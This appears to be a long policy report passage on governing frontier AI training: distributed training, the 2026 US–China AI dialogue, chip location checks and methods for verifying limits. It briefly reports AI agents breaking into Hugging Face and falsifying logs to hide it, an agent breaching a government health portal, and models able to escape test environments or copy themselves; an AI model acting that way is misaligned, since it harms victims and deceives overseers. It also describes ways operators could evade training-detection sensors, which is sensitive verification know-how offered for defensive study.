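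Companies have already spread training out on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 km apart. In July 2026, DriveNets (2026), which sells networking equipment, announced that it had joined two clusters of H200 chips 52 miles apart with a connection of 111.2 terabits a second. At that speed, the two terabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model would cross in about 0.14 seconds.

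Companies spread training runs over several data centers mainly because of power. Clusters of more than 100,000 chips can need more electricity and cooling than one site can supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*. Google has designed a network, Virgo, to treat a whole campus as one system. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single large campus where they can get the power, because links between sites can fail and every site needs its own permits.

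The same technology would work across borders. Fifty-two miles is more than enough to connect Johor, in southern Malaysia, with Singapore or the Indonesian island of Batam. Aolani's planned sites in Malaysia and the Philippines are much farther apart, but a method like Google's needs far less network capacity between sites.

### What this means for rules that count sites

A cap on the size of each data center would not limit the size of a training run. If a government banned sites above one gigawatt, a company could link ten one-gigawatt sites and train the same model as on a ten-gigawatt campus. To limit training runs, a cap has to apply to each run or to all the chips one company uses. The November rule already adds up linked data centers. The EU and California count a model's total training compute wherever the chips are, although they rely largely on the developer's own figures.

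Volunteer networks fall below such limits because they are small. Twenty participants with eight B200s each have a combined TPP of 5.8 million, less than half the November threshold even if BIS counted them as a single data center. Epoch AI points out that governments cannot control the models these networks are able to train by regulating large data centers. For now those models are far below the frontier, but they will improve as the networks grow and as developers learn to train equally good models with less compute.

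Spreading a run over several countries also weakens each host government's power to stop it. In ordinary training, a government that shut one of eight equal sites would stall the run, at least until the company had reorganized the other seven. With Google's method, those seven carry on and the remaining work takes about a seventh longer. Google designed the method to survive hardware failures, but a government-ordered shutdown affects the run in the same way. To stop the run, the hosts would have to act together, or someone with authority over the company would have to intervene.

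### What a large run still needs

Dividing a run among sites does not make it cheaper. A developer needs about 14,700 B200s at 35 percent utilization to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days. If it spreads the work over eight sites with DiLoCo and needs 1.5 times as much compute to make up for the lost quality, it needs about 22,000 B200s. At Indosat's price, those 22,000 chips cost about $960 million, and they draw some 37 megawatts, not counting cooling.

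Someone has to make and sell those chips, and someone has to finance them. Nvidia would notice an order of that size even if it were split among eight addresses, provided it knew they were all for the same customer. The largest runs would also still be easy to notice at each site. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt plan, every data center draws at least 300 megawatts, more than the 240 megawatts of OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, at the time.

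Few people have the skills for this kind of training. Douillard, Rush and colleagues list 25 contributors and advisers, all at Google, and their method runs on Pathways, software that Google had been developing for years. Covenant AI and Prime Intellect have shown that small teams can organize much smaller runs, and both publish their methods. A frontier developer would also need researchers to choose the data, run the preliminary experiments and fix the model when training goes wrong. Most of these researchers work for a few well-known companies.

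## The US–China talks of 2026

Nearly all the companies that could carry out a frontier training run are American or Chinese, and their home governments can give them orders wherever the companies rent chips. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could therefore cover runs that no single host country can stop. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents, but not to limit training, admit inspectors or stop at any shared threshold of capability.

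| Commitment | Announced | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits | September 25 | Both governments' written summaries |
| Channel for AI incidents | September 25 | Both governments' written summaries |
| More cooperation on AI | November 19 | Chinese summary |
| Human involvement in military decisions | November 20 | US Treasury secretary's television interview |
| "Joint guardrails" on AI | November 20 | Trump's press conference |

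### From trade talks to an AI dialogue

US and Chinese officials held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired the session, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

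At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, each government published its own summary. The American summary, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, announced a channel for incidents and a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November. China's eight-point list, in Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), includes the same two commitments under point seven.

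The summaries differ over the name of the technology. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese list uses "artificial intelligence", and the foreign ministry said only that it respected the American term, according to 羊城派's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). The disagreement is harmless, but a limit on training would need a much more careful joint text, since the two governments describe even an agreement on a name differently.

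Neither summary defines "incident". The American summary also leaves out which agencies would run the channel and how it would work, as Arab48 notes in *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026).

### What would trigger a warning

Before the summit, Bessent said the channel might cover out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger for using it would be an agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Nearly 700 agents took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

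Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher bar, with the two governments concentrating on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might then go unreported even if it hit a Chinese company. A low bar would produce more warnings and more false alarms, but each government would also learn of failures before they hurt anyone, which is more useful for deciding whether to slow down.

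The two governments can only tell each other about accidents they know about. Triolo argues that both first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then need an agreed threshold for telling the other side and technical staff to run the system. California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident to the state, which would be far too slow for an alert between governments.

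*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some have compared the channel to the Cold War's red telephone. The comparison is imperfect because satellites could detect a missile launch even if nobody called, while a training accident inside a company may leave no trace abroad. The company's government can easily stay silent about such an accident and would have reasons to, since a report could reveal how capable the company's systems are and how badly the company controls them. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

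If the reports were shared, they could still affect the prospects for pacing. The more a government fears losing control of its AI, the less it expects to gain by racing alone. Evidence of repeated escapes could therefore make it more willing to accept mutual restraint, though reports of accidents that people contained easily could make it less willing.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might be close to the most that US–China relations would allow. He argued that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

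### Shenzhen

Bessent set out a fuller agenda nine days before the November meeting. He expected the two sides to compare ways to test advanced models before release and to keep human judgment in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing test methods would be a step towards a shared threshold, because the two governments cannot agree on when a model is too dangerous to release if they measure the danger differently.

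The leaders' meeting on November 19 produced nothing that specific. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control at all times, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi both thought at least minimal limits would be a good thing, but that when NBC asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions.

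The next day Bessent disclosed the agreement on military AI. He described it in two ways in the same interview, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In one version, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, and in the other, neither country should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would violate the first version but not the second.

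"Involved" is vague too, since an officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council agrees with the principle, but warns in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that without clearly defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine. He also notes that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its opponents, and a required human check would reduce that advantage. No written statement from the summit contains the agreement. Even a precise version would restrict only how armies use AI, leaving companies free to develop it at any speed.

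It is unclear whether the dialogue due by November took place. In October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman declined to say when it would be held, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. UDN later reported that the two sides had set it for November 27 and had been working online and in person on the agenda and participant list. The White House had promised only an "exchange", so it could also count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as that exchange. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic goal was for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

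### Trump's case against slowing down

The day after Xi's state visit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". His reasons, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, were that China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind, and that a country in the lead has nothing to gain by opening its technology to a rival. He said the United States led by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and added that some people said two.

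This is a high estimate. Amodei, who also worries about China, thinks US developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, and in the summer Moonshot's Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models. But if Trump is right, the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down than Amodei thinks. A 90-day wait would use up only a quarter of a one-year lead and an eighth of a two-year lead. A long lead is therefore a poor reason to reject a short delay, unless the delays recur with every model or the lead would probably disappear anyway.

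Trump's second reason is a stronger objection to some safeguards than to others. An inspector who examined a company's training code might learn how to copy it. A warning that an agent had escaped, or a count of the chips in a building, would reveal much less.

By November Trump sounded less opposed to limits. At his press conference on the 20th he said that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details or date. He was under pressure at home, where a growing number of technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. But he also said at the press conference that "Whoever wins SI wins", as quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). If he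 believes that, he will probably accept guardrails against accidents long before he accepts a limit on the speed of AI development.

Trump's government also objects to the institutions that might supervise a limit. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role, alongside talks with Washington, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). The two positions leave room for a bilateral deal, but not for an international inspectorate that both countries would accept.

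### What China might want

Trump sees China's interest in safety as a way to hold back the United States, the leader in AI. China would benefit if only the United States slowed down, and nothing Xi has said in these talks commits Chinese developers to a slower pace. A country can keep AI under human control and still build it as fast as possible, provided the control works.

Some Chinese observers are similarly suspicious of Washington. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seemed to want the two countries to manage the risks jointly while it kept its technological advantage. If each government believes the other is seeking an advantage, even a sincere safety proposal will look like an attempt to preserve or overturn the American lead.

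China's draft export controls are some evidence that Beijing has its own worries about AI. They would forbid the export of models with strong abilities to escape test environments or copy themselves. Chinese officials would have little reason to regulate those dangers if they thought Americans had invented them. But the draft restricts only exports, so a Chinese company could still build such a model and use it at home.

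Beijing may care most about chips. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that China needs to stop export controls from escalating and that Trump is Xi's best means of doing so. On this reading, the AI dialogue is useful to Beijing partly because it keeps Trump invested in the relationship. The dialogue could still be worthwhile, since a government can want relief from chip controls and also fear losing control of its own AI systems.

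A proposal that required both countries to give something up would reveal more about their intentions than speeches do. For example, Washington could offer to delay its next frontier models if Beijing delayed its own and let outsiders verify the delay. A refusal would not prove bad faith, because Beijing might doubt the checks, but the two governments would at least be arguing about the terms of a deal instead of each other's motives. Nothing they announced in 2026 required either of them to decide whether to make such a concession.

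### Chip controls and the price of trust

On November 16, two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced its rule restricting how Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

Supporters of chip controls argue that if Chinese developers have fewer chips, American ones can spend longer on safety without losing the lead. This is why Amodei wants controls alongside domestic limits. Bessent makes a related argument, that the American lead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, but he uses it as a reason to stay ahead. Extra time improves safety only if companies or the government use it for safety work.

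The opposing argument is that controls destroy the trust an agreement would need. A government losing access to chips has good reason to think its rival wants to win, and may treat a proposal to slow down as part of the same effort. It also has more reason to build its own supply, which would leave Washington with less influence later. Trump conceded the point about supply in November, when he said that if the United States did not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves".

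Both arguments can be correct at once. In an assurance game where each state gets 3 if both slow, 1 if both race and 2 if it races alone, each should slow if it thinks the other probably will. Now suppose that chip controls raise the American payoff for slowing alone from 0 to 0.5, because China can no longer catch up so fast. With *p* as the probability that China slows, the United States should slow if:

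3*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which gives *p* > 1/3

Because of the controls, Washington needs less trust in Beijing than before to slow down. Beijing will still slow down only if it thinks Washington is more than 50 percent likely to do the same, and the controls may have cut its estimate of that likelihood from 60 percent to 40. If so, Beijing will race, and Washington, expecting this, will race too, since its payoff from slowing down alone is still only 0.5, compared with 1 from racing. The controls will then have made an agreement less likely, even though they made Washington more willing to slow down.

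The November summit is weak evidence about which effect is larger. Xi broke with decades of precedent to greet Trump at the airport despite the new rule, and the two sides pledged more cooperation on AI. The rule did not end the talks. But the pledge required neither country to give anything up, so it does not show whether Beijing would accept a limit that required a sacrifice under the same pressure.

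The talks also link the two subjects because Bessent and He lead both the trade consultations and the AI dialogue, and Bessent's department helped draft the chip rule. This makes a bargain easier, since the same people could exchange looser controls for restraint in training, but a dispute over chips or minerals could also delay work on the incident channel. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November, and the wider trade truce runs only until January.

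Washington has little to offer in such a bargain unless it sells better chips. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* notes that it had already eased controls on Nvidia's H200, but Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of them. Access to Blackwell chips would be worth much more to China, but would cut the American lead if Beijing then broke the deal. A cautious deal would release chips in small batches as China met agreed conditions, which would require a way to verify compliance.

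### The other countries

Roughly 18 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 is outside the United States and China, some of it in American-owned data centers. If the same share applies to the world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, other countries host about 3.6 million. About 29,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days, so the chips in those countries could in principle do more than 100 such runs at once. If the United States and China agreed to prevent such runs, they would need the host countries' help to make sure that none took place there.

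Host governments could offer records of who rents the chips, access for inspectors and the power to shut a site down. Malaysia is considering a law that would provide some of the records, but neither Malaysia nor Singapore enforces other countries' unilateral controls. They might be more willing to support an agreement that China had also signed, because enforcing it would not mean siding with Washington.

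Trump may make the countries that host data centers less important before anyone approaches them. He said on November 20 that his government would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad. That would be hard to reconcile with the remote-access rule, which lets American-owned data centers in Malaysia receive chips without a license if the supplier reports them. If he follows through, more of the world's compute will be under American jurisdiction, where one government could stop it. The host countries could respond by turning to local and Chinese operators, whose data centers would be harder for the US government to monitor.

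The Netherlands has influence further up the supply chain because chip factories need ASML's machines. After talks in Beijing, its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said that export controls were a Dutch decision and that a US bill to tighten limits on chipmaking tools for China should not pass, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. In a joint statement, he and his Chinese counterpart also supported international rules for military AI and a role for the United Nations. The Dutch government could withhold new machines from a country that broke a pacing agreement, but this would take effect slowly because chips already installed would keep running.

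Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a pacing agreement that limited chip production would have to work there. Taiwan was discussed at the Shenzhen negotiations but did not take part in them. Xi warned Trump to handle the Taiwan question properly, and Trump replied that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence.

The European Union's main contribution would be access to its market. The AI Office can already test a model, order its recall and fine its provider, and these powers apply to both American and Chinese companies. They would help enforce a limit against any developer that wants European customers, but would do little about a model that a company kept for its own research.

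Australia agreed in November to set up its own AI dialogue with China, covering safety, governance and applications, according to UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said Australia was writing AI standards because it wanted to shape the technology's future. Australia has a direct interest in incident warnings after the breach of its health data portal, but the channel Trump and Xi agreed on is only for their two governments.

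Middle powers such as these would have more influence as a group. If hosts, toolmakers and large markets adopted the same conditions, a company that moved a training run to escape one country's rules would face the same rules in the next, and neither Washington nor Beijing could easily play one member off against another. But the members' interests differ. Malaysia earns money from data centers and the Netherlands from chipmaking machines, and a slowdown could reduce both countries' sales.

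They also lack an obvious place to negotiate. Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20, which includes many of the larger middle powers, not to govern AI. Trump is to host the G20 summit in Miami in December, where he and Xi are likely to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

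## Checking where chips are and what they are running

If the United States and China agreed to limit training, each would want proof that the other was complying. They would need to know where the advanced chips are and what they are running. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress whose sponsors want to catch smugglers, would help locate chips but reveal much less about how they are used.

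### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025), and the Senate put it into its version of the annual defense bill. On December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include it in the final defense package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed the defense bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law. The Trump administration had not endorsed it by early November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

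The June text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced AI chip that goes abroad. The mechanism must reliably show whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip. On-site audits would qualify, as would electronic location checks and regular statements from a trusted company that it still has all its chips. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies, so it might require audits from a small Malaysian operator but only regular statements from Microsoft.

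The bill does not direct Commerce to require kill switches or hardware changes, and it does not cover chips inside the United States. It allows but does not require Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, wants that record to be compulsory because inspectors could later use it to verify a treaty. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" audits would give an operator time to move chips before the auditors arrive. Commerce could fix that by auditing at short notice.

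The timetable is slow. The original bill allowed 180 days for the first requirements. Under the June text, Commerce has two years to assess stronger mechanisms and another two to require them, so they might not arrive until the end of 2030.

### How a signal's delay limits a chip's location

The electronic check measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a "landmark" server at a known place sends the signal, and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. Without that proof, any computer near the landmark could answer for a missing chip.

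No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km a second. If the reply arrives *t* seconds after the question, the signal has traveled to the chip and back in that time, so:

distance ≤ 300,000 km/s × *t* / 2

If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to reach a chip and return, the chip is at most 1,500 km away (300,000 km/s × 0.010 s / 2). Light in optical fiber travels about two-thirds as fast, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. The chip is usually closer than this, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to compute its reply.

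An operator can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look nearer, because no reply can travel faster than light. Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Johor and the landmark is in Singapore. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds even at the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules Shanghai out. A reply after 40 milliseconds does not show whether the chip is in Johor, since the network may be busy.

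The method is less useful near borders. Guangzhou is about 800 km from Hanoi, so a chip smuggled from Vietnam to Guangzhou could pass a 10-millisecond test from a landmark in Hanoi. A 2-millisecond reply through fiber would put the chip within 200 km of the landmark. Several landmarks narrow the area further, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

The check also depends on the chip's key staying secret. Anyone who extracted the key could answer from the approved country while the chip was used somewhere else. An unplugged chip gives no answer, which is a good reason to send an inspector but doesn't show where the chip has gone.

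### Nvidia's software

According to Eastland, Nvidia and other companies in an industry group used to argue that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in AI chips to install its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. Its chief executive faced a Senate hearing on export controls three days later. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also inspect sites after delivery. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for operators who refuse.

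Fleet Intelligence runs on the customer's servers. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* reports that it collects basic information about the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia manages, and that Fleet Intelligence is neither a GPS device nor a remote off switch. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that Fleet Intelligence uses signal delay to estimate location.

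Nvidia's own software makes it hard to argue that such checks are infeasible. It is less certain that the software works against a dishonest operator, since a smuggler has no reason to install it, and the 100,000 chips it covers are only about 1 percent of the world's AI compute. Cost is a stronger objection, because the bill could create new compliance expenses for Nvidia, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

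### Evidence of smuggling

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade and procurement records for restricted Nvidia chips that had reached China. It found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that traders had diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, usually as part of larger contracts.

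The universities paid about $30,000 a chip. At that price, the 50 shipments contained around 440 chips, so C4ADS documented roughly 500 in all. That is less than 0.1% of the number Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in through 2025. The records are good evidence that these routes exist, but weak evidence of how many chips move through them. C4ADS considers its figures almost certainly too low because it counted only chips named in the documents.

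Location checks would make these routes riskier for new chips. They would have less effect on chips already in China, because the bill's requirement applies when somebody exports or transfers a chip.

### What a cloud operator can see

The 36,000 chips that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia could pass every location check, since they would be where their owner said they were. A government would have to ask the operator, Aolani, who was using them and for what.

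An operator knows who signed the contract, who pays and how many chips the tenant has. The November rule gives it a legal reason to find out who owns the tenant. The operator can also measure the electricity each rack draws and the amount of data going in and out. If it controls the servers' basic software, it can take readings from the chips too. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine such readings, including temperature, memory use and clock speed, which recent Nvidia chips can report every second without slowing down. None of these readings exposes the tenant's code, data or weights.

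Tenants hide the rest of their activity from the operator for ordinary commercial reasons. They encrypt their traffic, and their contracts often forbid the operator to look further. A tenant that rents whole servers may control all the software on them, so the operator can monitor them only through its electricity meters and network equipment. Some chips can also keep a tenant's work encrypted in memory, so that even someone who controls the server cannot read it.

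The amount of network traffic can still indicate what the chips are being used for. A company serving a model to millions of users sends a constant stream of small replies, while a company training a model may load its data at the start and download a few terabytes of weights at the end. If a tenant does both at the same site, its traffic is much harder to interpret.

Electricity limits how much computing can have taken place, because every operation uses energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how tight this limit is. The limit can be quite loose. In 41 days, ByteDance's 36,000 chips would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations at 35 percent of their published speed and 2.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> at full speed. An operator that knew only that the chips had been busy could not tell which total they had performed, or whether they had been serving users instead.

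### Telling training from inference

Inference, which means using a finished model to answer requests, leaves a different physical trace from training because it never updates the weights. During an update, a chip mostly moves data to and from memory, and its power use dips. In a large training cluster, the chips also pause together to exchange results, so the whole site's power use rises and falls about once a second.

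Four studies in 2026 tried to detect these patterns. Rahman and Tajdari used readings from the chips themselves, testing nine types of Nvidia chip. An operator could falsify those readings, so *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current sensor clamped around the power cables of a single H200.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also measured the current of one H200. The software learned only the work the operator had declared, not what training looks like, and raised an alarm when the current looked different. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single meter measuring the power of a whole site.

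| Study | Result without special disguise | Result against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | All 188 hidden episodes detected, typically in 3 seconds | None detected if the operator corrupts the reference recording |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of runs detected in five minutes | At least 87% of runs detected in a day |

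The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. To evade the site meter, an operator has to drastically vary the amount of work in each training step. In small-scale tests, doing so took 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result.

Corrupting the reference recording is much easier. Kimpson set the alarm's threshold by first recording the operator's permitted work. An operator who slipped a minute and a half of training into 28 minutes of that recording could later run training alongside inference without setting off the alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely.

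False alarms are a problem even with an honest operator. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flags about 3 percent of work that isn't training. If 10 of 1,000 jobs are hidden training, it will flag nearly all 10, plus about 30 of the 990 other jobs, so three out of four alarms would be false. A tool like this is useful for deciding where to send inspectors, but a government could not accuse a rival based on its results.

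None of the four studies measured a real cluster of thousands of chips. They also treat training and inference as separate, but modern reinforcement learning consists largely of inference. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run, sensors would have classified about four-fifths of the work as inference, even though all of it was done to train the model.

### Designs for an agreement between rivals

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) shaped much of the later research. Shavit proposed tracking chips from the factory and having them save occasional snapshots of the weights they were training. Inspectors would collect snapshots from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training record that explained those snapshots.

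Later reviews add other methods. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six "layers": security features inside chips, network monitors, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think each layer could eventually verify an agreement by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat them all. They also expect states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

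**Chip inventories.** Each country would declare its chips, and inspectors would compare the list with production records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that this is feasible for new chips because TSMC makes nearly all of the advanced ones and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Existing chips are harder to inventory, and the paper estimates that the owners of around a million remain unknown.

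A country could hide some of those chips in a secret data center. Satellites reliably detect sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. A site a tenth of that size can use the same kind of cooling as a hotel or a supermarket. At 40 percent utilization, 10,000 H100s, near the limit of reliable detection, could complete a frontier-sized training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 290 days. Deliberate concealment raises that limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

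**Re-running samples.** An inspector takes two consecutive snapshots from a training record, repeats the training between them and checks that the result matches the second snapshot. This takes far less computation than repeating the whole run. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents a system that does this for fine-tuning. The system records the values that pass between blocks of a model's layers, then recomputes selected blocks inside a protected processor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that proof of training still requires research and development.

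Inspectors can detect false records by checking a modest number at random. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them, they find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. If one record in every thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96 percent chance of finding one. The number of checks needed does not depend on how many records there are. But sampling can't reveal work that the operator never recorded.

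**Sealed network monitors.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device to address that gap. The device sits on every cable between a data center and the outside world and computes hashes, or short digital fingerprints, of all the data that passes. The inspector keeps the hashes and the operator keeps the data. Later the inspector picks some hashes and the operator must produce the matching data, which a secure facility checks against the declared work. The operator could still train a model in secret but would struggle to get the weights out unnoticed.

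The device also rewrites parts of each message and changes its timing, because an operator could hide information in either. Optical splitters let the operator see everything that goes to the inspector. Neither party therefore has to trust a chip the other supplied, which matters a great deal between the United States and China.

**Inspectors, informants and spies** need the least new technology. Inspectors can count chips, trace cables and question staff, and AI Frontiers argues that these simple techniques would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. A frontier run involves many people, any of whom might talk. In May the US Senate passed a separate bill that would give people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Money and legal protection would be less persuasive to an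 engineer in a state that punishes informants severely.

| Method | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chip inventories | Sales and customs records exist; no shared US–Chinese register |
| Location checks | In commercial use; untested against a determined state |
| Power sensors | Laboratory tests on single chips; simulations of whole sites |
| Re-running samples | Research systems; not ready for a frontier run |
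| Network monitors | Design only |
| Inspections and interviews | Familiar from other industries; no AI agreement provides for them |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Available now, with uncertain results |

There are few estimates of how long the missing technology would take to develop. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version of their device in a few months. A version that two rival governments would accept would take longer, because each would want its own experts to try to break it. Governments that wanted an agreement in 2027 would have to rely mainly on inventories, inspectors and intelligence, and add the devices later.

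### When cheating fails to pay

Verification does not have to catch every violation. If *G* is what a cheater gains, *P* is the penalty and *d* is the chance of detection, cheating fails to pay when:

*d* × *P* > *G*

Suppose a secret training run is worth $10 billion to a country, and the penalty, perhaps a loss of chip supplies and trade, would cost it $15 billion. At a monitored site with an 87 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty is about $13 billion, which is more than the gain. At a hidden site with only a 50 percent chance, the expected penalty is $7.5 billion, which is less than the gain. The penalty would have to exceed $20 billion to deter the hidden run.

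This assumes that the cheater keeps the gain even when caught, which is realistic if inspectors discover the run after it has finished, since nobody can recall copied weights. If they discover it early enough to stop it, the cheater gains only when it escapes detection, and the condition becomes *d* × *P* > (1 − *d*) × *G*. With an 87 percent chance of detection, a penalty of $1.5 billion is enough if inspectors can stop the run, compared with $11.5 billion if they detect it too late.

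Delay also makes the penalty a weaker deterrent. A government may care less about penalties that come later, or expect the new model to make it strong enough to resist sanctions. If each year of delay takes a fifth off the $15 billion, the expected penalty at 87 percent is $10.4 billion after one year and $8.4 billion after two. Cheating is barely unprofitable with a one-year delay and becomes profitable with a two-year delay. Delays this long are plausible, given how long the Megaspeed investigations have taken.

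The cost of hiding a run reduces the gain from cheating. If the run normally needs $1 billion of compute and disguising it takes 93 to 267 percent more, the net gain falls from $10 billion to between $7.3 billion and $9.1 billion. Weak sensors can therefore deter some cheating by making it more expensive.

No realistic penalty would deter a government that expects the winner of the race to dominate the world. Against such a government, verification is useful mainly if it gives other governments enough warning to stop the training run or resume their own work.

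### Privacy, security and sovereignty

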